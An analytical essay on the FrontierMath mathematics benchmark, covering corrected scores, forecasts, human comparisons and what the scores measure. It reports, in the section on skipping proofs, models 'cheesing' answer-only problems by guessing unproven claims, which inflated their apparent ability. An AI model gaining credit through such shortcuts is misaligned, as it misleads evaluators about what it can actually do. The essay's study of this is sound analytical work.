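The two scores also give a separate estimate of the share of faulty problems. If the faulty problems were about as hard as the others once corrected, GPT-5.2 would have solved 67% of the sound problems in the original set. Its overall score of 40.3% would then mean that it had no chance on about 40% of the problems, making the highest possible score about 60%. That 40% is between the third that the AI-assisted review flagged and the 43% of Tiers 1–3 that Epoch AI changed or removed.

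GPT-5.2 may not have been the best model of December 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on the original problems, but Epoch AI marked ten of its answers wrong because of server errors, and it could have reached 41% without them. Epoch AI's comparison gives no corrected score for Gemini 3 Pro, so 67% is the best available figure for the end of 2025, though a model could have scored higher.

Comparisons on Tier 4 are less precise because each problem is worth more than two points:

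| Model | Original Tier 4 | Corrected Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Below 10% | 5% |

GPT-5.2's original score comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model before*, and GPT-5 Pro's comes from Epoch AI. GPT-5 Pro's original score predates Epoch AI's increase in the token limit, so the larger limit may explain part of its gain. Claude Opus 4.5 solved only about two of the 41 corrected problems. Weak models gain little from the correction because they cannot solve most of the problems even when the problems are sound.

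Digital Applied reports a much larger jump for GPT-5.5, from about 35% to 72.5%. The 35% corresponds to 17 of the 48 original problems. Even if GPT-5.5 had solved those 17 again and all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored only 71%. If the reported figures are right, luck or different test settings must also have raised the score.

### Was the survey's 40% accurate?

The survey median of 40% almost matched the official result, but a comparison with GPT-5.2's corrected score gives a very different picture:

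| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Value | Compared with 40.7% (original) | Compared with 67% (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, before o3 | About 11% | 30 points too low | 56 points too low |
| Survey, all respondents | 40% | 0.7 points too low | 27 points too low |
| Survey, after o3 | About 51% | 10 points too high | 16 points too low |
| Metaculus, February 2025 | 65.7% | 25 points too high | 1 point too low |

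Grading the forecasts by the last column would be unfair because the forecasters started from scores on the original problems, which the errors had also lowered. The survey listed o3 at 24%. If 40% of the problems were faulty, o3 would have scored about 40% on a set without faulty problems, and respondents would presumably have given higher forecasts.

Whether the median forecast was right about the models' ability depends on how respondents made their forecasts. Suppose one respondent expected o3's score to rise by two-thirds during 2025. She would have forecast 40% on the original set and 67% on a sound one, and both would have been right. Suppose another expected models to solve 42% of the sound problems by the end of the year and subtracted a little for an error rate of 5%. He would also have forecast 40%, but he would have greatly underestimated the models, and his forecast would have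 matched the score only because more problems were faulty than he expected.

The median does not show which kind of reasoning was more common. It was an accurate forecast of the score, but it is weak evidence that respondents understood how good the models would be at mathematics.

Errors spread evenly over the problems lower early and late scores by the same proportion, so a forecast that a score will double can still be right. But those errors can cause a forecast that the score will pass a fixed level, such as 85%, to fail even if models improve as fast as expected.

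### What happens to the 70% cap?

Burnham's 70% cap left 30% of the problems unsolved. After allowing for a 10% error rate, Epoch AI concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond the models of October 2025.

The later error estimates undermine that conclusion. If a third of the problems were faulty and earned no points, even a perfect solver could not have reached 70%. The 165 problems that models had solved would be 85% of the sound ones. The 125 unsolved problems would include 97 faulty ones and only 28 sound ones that were still too hard, or about 10% of the whole set.

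Faulty problems also make Burnham's extra check less informative. In that check, GPT-5 tried ten unsolved problems 100 more times each and solved none. On the same assumptions, about eight of the ten would have been faulty, so GPT-5 may have failed most of them because the answer key was wrong or the question was incomplete.

The cap was still correct for the original problems, which were the ones Burnham was estimating scores on. But it was weaker evidence of the models' limits than it seemed. GPT-5 Pro, which came out in October 2025 and was not among the models he counted, has scored 56% on the corrected Tiers 1–3, according to Epoch AI. That is close to the 57% that all his models had reached together in 127 runs on the original set.

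### Better models or better problems?

The best published score on Tiers 1–3 rose by about 46 points, from 40.7% in December 2025 to 87% in June 2026. One way to divide the rise is to correct the problems first and then change the model. GPT-5.2's corrected score of 67% is about 26 points above the December result, and Claude Fable 5 scored 20 points higher than that. By this method, the correction accounts for 57% of the rise.

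One can also calculate the split by changing the model first and correcting the problems second. The December result was about 61% of GPT-5.2's score on the corrected problems. If the same proportion applied to Claude Fable 5, it would have scored about 53% on the original problems. Better models would then account for 12 points of the rise, and the correction for the other 34 points, or 74%.

The two methods disagree because a stronger model loses more points to faulty problems. Neither order is more correct than the other, so we can only say that the correction accounts for between just over half and three-quarters of the rise. Testing Claude Fable 5 on the original problems would replace the 53% estimate with a measurement.

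That test would still not show whether the corrected problems had become easier. Adding a missing assumption makes a question answerable, but it can also give the solver a hint about the method. A higher score on a corrected problem may therefore reflect fairer marking, an easier question or both.

The corrected scores are consistent with steady progress and do not suggest a sudden leap in ability in spring 2026. They were 56% for GPT-5 Pro in October, 67% for GPT-5.2 in December and 87% for Claude Fable 5 in June. On an S-shaped curve like the one Epoch AI fitted in *AI in 2030*, the ratio of solved to unsolved problems doubles at regular intervals. Here it doubled about every 96 days between October and December and every 106 days between December and June. However, three scores from two companies are too few to establish a trend.

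At that pace, the best model would have passed 70% on the corrected problems around the beginning of January 2026. Epoch AI's curve had projected 70% for the first half of that year, so its timing was about right for the corrected problems, even though Epoch AI had fitted the curve to scores lowered by the errors.

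## Why did human difficulty predict AI scores poorly?

Human difficulty predicted reasonably well which problems AI models would solve first, since problems that people found hard were mostly hard for models too, but it predicted poorly how soon models would solve them. Models could draw on more of the literature than any one mathematician, and they could earn a point without proving anything. They also became much more reliable at long chains of reasoning soon after the launch.

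### How did people do on the same problems?

The best direct comparison comes from the competition that Epoch AI held at MIT. The participants, about forty in all, were either outstanding mathematics undergraduates or specialists who had or were pursuing a graduate degree. They formed eight teams and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could search the web and write code, but not use generative AI or ask anyone outside their team.

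Epoch AI wanted to compare reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge, so it chose problems to suit the participants. Seven were general problems for strong undergraduates. The other 16 were Tier 3 (research-level) problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. Each Tier 3 problem was worth two points instead of one, and teams got a bonus point for each field in which they solved a problem. The winning team received $1,000.

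Each team solved between three and six problems, and the average score was 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved five (22%) at its medium setting, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five. Together, the teams solved eight different problems (35%).

The average probably understates what a well-chosen team could do, because none of the eight teams had specialists in all four research fields. The 35% figure is too generous to people because it allows them up to eight attempts at each problem, while o4-mini had only one. Epoch AI put human performance on these 23 problems at around 20–30%. People would probably have done better with more time. o4-mini spent 5 to 20 minutes on a problem, while participants who answered a survey spent about 40 minutes on their favourite one.

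The competition also had a harder mix of problems than the full benchmark, with 70% from Tier 3 instead of 40%. Epoch AI therefore recalculated the results using the full benchmark's mix, which raised the team average to about 30% and the combined result to 52%. Anson Ho used roughly this range for human performance in his forecast.

Epoch AI had doubts about this adjustment, because the same calculation gave o4-mini about 37%, almost twice the 19% it scored on the full benchmark. The Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems in the competition may have been easier than most problems in those tiers. There were also very few of them. The published percentages fit only one breakdown by tier:

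| Tier | Problems | Solved by o4-mini | Solved by at least one team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 2 | 2 |

After the adjustment, each of the three Tier 2 problems is worth 13 points. If o4-mini had missed one of the two it solved, its adjusted score would have been 23% instead of 37%.

All five problems that o4-mini solved were among the eight that at least one team solved. If human and AI difficulty were unrelated, this would happen about one time in 600. The agreement may be weaker on the rest of the benchmark, where obscure knowledge matters more.

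### Did models simply know more?

A problem can be hard for a mathematician because it depends on a result from another field, but models have an advantage on such problems. Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025), in *Beyond benchmark scores*, asked 14 mathematicians to review 29 of o3-mini's reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working on a problem. The mathematicians all agreed that the model was extremely knowledgeable. In about two-thirds of the traces, they gave it at least 3 out of 5 for using relevant results, and the model often found the right theorem even when the problem's author had hidden which technique to use.

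Web search extends this advantage. It probably explains why ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model in Epoch AI's October 2025 comparison solved, although none of the problems can be solved just by looking up the answer.

Sometimes a model finds work that even the problem's author doesn't know. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. According to Epoch AI, the problem's author had never heard of the preprint. The problem was much easier for someone who had the preprint than for someone who knew only what the author knew.

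But knowledge explains only part of the rise in scores. The 14 problems are 5% of the private set, and ChatGPT Agent solved 142 problems in total over its 16 runs. The models tested at launch had learned from huge amounts of text too, yet none solved more than 2% of the problems. o4-mini scored slightly higher in the MIT competition than on the full benchmark, even though Epoch AI had chosen problems for the competition that required less specialised knowledge.

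The models' memory was also unreliable. About 75% of the o3-mini traces contained invented or misremembered material, such as wrong formulas. The model also tried to fetch information from web addresses that did not exist.

### How often did models skip the proof?

FrontierMath checks only the final answer, so a model can get credit for a problem without producing the argument that makes it hard for a mathematician. Ho and colleagues call this "cheesing" a problem and describe a case involving o3-mini. The intended solution required proving an intermediate claim. The model conjectured the correct claim through informal reasoning, made no attempt to prove it, and used it to calculate the correct answer.

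The actual problem is private, but a much simpler one shows how this saves work. Suppose the problem is to find the sum of the first million odd numbers. The first few sums are 1, 4, 9 and 16, all square numbers. A solver who assumes that the pattern continues will get the correct answer, 1,000,000² or one trillion, without proving why the pattern holds.

Of the 29 traces, 13 ended in a correct answer. In more than half of these 13, o3-mini solved the problem entirely as intended, but in a substantial minority it used a shortcut. These shortcuts made it look better at mathematics than it was. The sample came from a run by OpenAI on a subset of the problems, so the proportion of shortcuts may differ in other samples.

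The mathematicians who wrote Tier 4 saw similar shortcuts at their symposium in Berkeley. Asok (2025) reports in *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* that a model could answer some problems by solving a much simpler, related problem. He writes that in an exam this would count as "getting the right answer for the wrong reason" and would fail.

Epoch AI's rule against guessing excludes blind guesses, but educated guesses based on a pattern are harder to prevent. A contributor who commented on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* thought the problems varied greatly in how easy they were to guess. This contributor had treated resistance to guessing as a critical requirement, but Daniel Litt, another contributor, wrote that he had not fully absorbed that requirement.

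According to Epoch AI, the numerical shortcuts that models used on Jay Pantone's Tier 4 problems gave valid solutions. Models are also good at long calculations. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* found that xAI's model handled involved computations well and tended to grind through the details, while its proofs were improving from a low base.

Skipping the proof can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Suppose you join every pair of points on a circle with a straight line, and no three lines cross at the same place inside it. One, two, three, four and five points divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give 31, not the 32 that the pattern suggests. In January 2026, a mathematician who had written an unsolved Tier 4 problem thought that models were failing it by making a plausible assumption, one he had discovered to be wrong only when he tried to prove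 it in his own research. Models have since solved every private problem in the corrected Tier 4, so either they have solved this one or Epoch AI has removed it.

### How well did the tiers separate the problems?

Across all the runs that Epoch AI had collected by October 2025, models solved a larger share of problems in the lower tiers, but the size of the gap varied between tests. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of all problems and over 28% of Tier 3 problems, which implies a rate of about a third for Tiers 1 and 2 together. When Epoch AI tested o3-mini at a lower setting, it did much better on Tier 1 than on the other two tiers.

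Scores on Tier 4 give a clearer picture of how much the ratings mattered:

| Model | Problem set | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | Corrected | 56% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Corrected | 67% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | Original | 50% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Corrected | 87% | 88% |

Epoch AI says a Tier 4 problem can take an expert weeks, and in 2025 Tier 4 was much harder for models than the other tiers, as intended. By June 2026, the difference had disappeared. GPT-5.2 reached 67% on Tiers 1–3 in December 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored well above that on Tier 4 six months later, so the extra difficulty delayed models by only about half a year.

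The mathematicians who wrote Tier 4 problems had little idea which problems would be hard for models. Most had written problems before the Berkeley symposium, and they spent much of the first day watching how models handled them. Asok reports that small changes to a problem could greatly affect how models responded. In algebraic geometry, the same question can often be stated in terms of shapes or in terms of algebra. Mathematicians switch easily between the two, but a model could respond differently to each version. Models applied standard methods in combinatorics well but could not draw or manipulate a simple knot diagram.

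Some problems that are easy for people were hard for models. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, written by a FrontierMath contributor, describes a test of o3-mini on a problem from a Hungarian school competition. The task is to decide whether a grasshopper can jump around the positive whole numbers, landing on each exactly once, so that the lengths of his jumps also include every positive whole number exactly once. He can, by repeatedly jumping far out to unused numbers, which leaves room to make the shortest missing jump or return to the smallest missing number. Five Hungarian pupils aged about 14 or 15 solved the problem, but o3-mini got the answer wrong every time. The contributor considered the problem easy and very standard, and took o3-mini's failure as a sign of how hard it is to predict which problems a model will solve.

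The time a person needs to solve a problem is also an unreliable measure of its difficulty. In an interview with Epoch AI, Litt pointed out that contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) have about an hour and a half per problem, but many professional mathematicians would take longer because they would fiddle around and lack the motivation of a contest. He thought the best way to judge difficulty might be to look at the finished proof, but that doesn't help a forecaster.

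### Why did the first scores reveal so little?

FrontierMath appeared just as developers were starting to train models to reason at length. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first of these models, solved only about 1% of the problems at launch. A token limit may have lowered its score. Auguste Poiroux, a member of the Lean community, noted two days after the launch that Epoch AI had limited models to 10,000 tokens per problem. OpenAI recommended allowing at least 25,000 for o1. Even Claude, Grok and GPT-4o, which did not reason at such length, reached the limit in more than 45% of their answers.

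Litt was surprised by how well reasoning models learned to apply known techniques, and he thinks the main change was that they could do so with high reliability. When solutions are long, a modest gain in reliability can raise a score a lot. A model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right 70% of the time will solve the problem about 3% of the time. At 90% per step, it will solve the problem about 35% of the time, without having learned any new mathematics.

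Longer reasoning also lets a model correct itself. Elliot Glazer, who had seen the traces from OpenAI's high-scoring o3-mini run, said in a reply to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* that the model had far more time to reason than ordinary users could give it, and that it often used that time to find and fix its mistakes.

FrontierMath was well suited to this kind of progress because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answers, as it can for every problem in the benchmark. Such training can reward a correct answer even if the argument behind it has gaps, which may be one reason o3-mini so rarely tried to prove its conjectures.

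Reinforcement learning explains the sudden rise better than knowledge or shortcuts do, since FrontierMath's answer format didn't change between its launch and the o3 announcement. But the published scores don't show how much of the rise came from reinforcement learning and how much from larger token limits, better tools or other changes in training. Because o1-preview already existed in November 2024, a forecaster could have known then that reasoning models were coming, but not how much they would improve.

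### Do the scores measure mathematical reasoning?

Some critics argued that the problems had never been as hard for a machine as they looked. *People aren't properly calibrated on FrontierMath*, posted on LessWrong just after the o3 announcement, argued that finding an answer in mathematics is easy compared with finding a solution. OpenAI had not said which tiers o3's correct answers came from, and nobody outside the company had reviewed o3's reasoning. The author wanted models to work on open problems instead.

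One commenter replied that open problems may be too hard for any model or person, in which case everyone scores zero and the test measures nothing. Another suggested a way to demand more certainty without requiring proofs. The model could choose which problems to answer, but a single wrong answer would reduce its whole score to zero. A model that submitted 100 answers, each with a 99% chance of being right, would have only a 37% chance of keeping its score. To do well, it would have to check its conjectures almost as carefully as a mathematician does.

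*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* draws on its author's experience helping to select problems for competitions with numerical answers. He found creative problems surprisingly hard to write. Often the idea is obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar problems, and the difficulty lies in the calculation. He suspected that many FrontierMath problems were like this, including some in Tier 3. The day after o3's announcement, Glazer had told him that he expected the model to "crush the IMO", where contestants must write proofs, but o3-mini could not solve recent IMO problems.

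That gap soon closed, and in July 2025 several models solved five of the six IMO problems. The critics were right that FrontierMath scores at the time did not show how well a model could write proofs, but the rise in scores was an early sign of real improvement.

Later criticism compares FrontierMath with other tests of reasoning. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models on computer-checkable proofs in formal logic that need almost no mathematical knowledge. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had beaten the average human team at MIT, consistently ranked in the bottom half. On one of the harder tasks it scored 6% and o3 scored 22%, although o4-mini had scored higher than o3 in Epoch AI's April 2025 tests of FrontierMath.

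This is good evidence that the two tests measure different abilities, but weaker evidence that FrontierMath scores are meaningless, because writing out every step in an unfamiliar notation is also unlike what mathematicians do. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often had a sound plan for a proof but made errors carrying it out. They also report very rapid progress, with the best models now doing well on several of the basic tasks.

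Proofs in ordinary language are closer to how mathematicians work, but marking them is slow and uncertain. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the company's attempts at research problems that their authors had already solved. OpenAI consulted experts and judged at least five of its proofs likely to be correct, but it stopped believing another that it had initially accepted. FrontierMath avoids this difficulty by checking only answers.

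### Was FrontierMath unusual?

Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI. Metaculus asked them to predict the best AI score on MATH, a set of secondary-school competition problems that models had nearly mastered by the time FrontierMath came out. For one date, the median forecast was 76.3%, and the middle half ranged from about 71% to 80%. The actual score was 69.6%, so most forecasters were too optimistic. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, forecasts were too low for hacking tasks and too high for software repairs.

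Mathematicians have misjudged difficulty outside benchmarks too. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that AI proofs of old conjectures have needed surprisingly few new ideas. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, suggests that a reputation for difficulty can sustain itself, because experts and students may spend less time on a problem they believe is hard. Terence Tao told Quanta Magazine that searching long lists of problems for "low-hanging fruit" is tedious work that people do not want to do, and that models are very good at it.

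Litt also thinks that many problems remain open mainly because too few people have worked on them. His example was the M₂₃ problem, which he called probably hard, but he was sure that mathematicians would solve it if the US government spent a substantial part of its annual mathematics budget on it. A team of people working with AI found the polynomial in August 2026.
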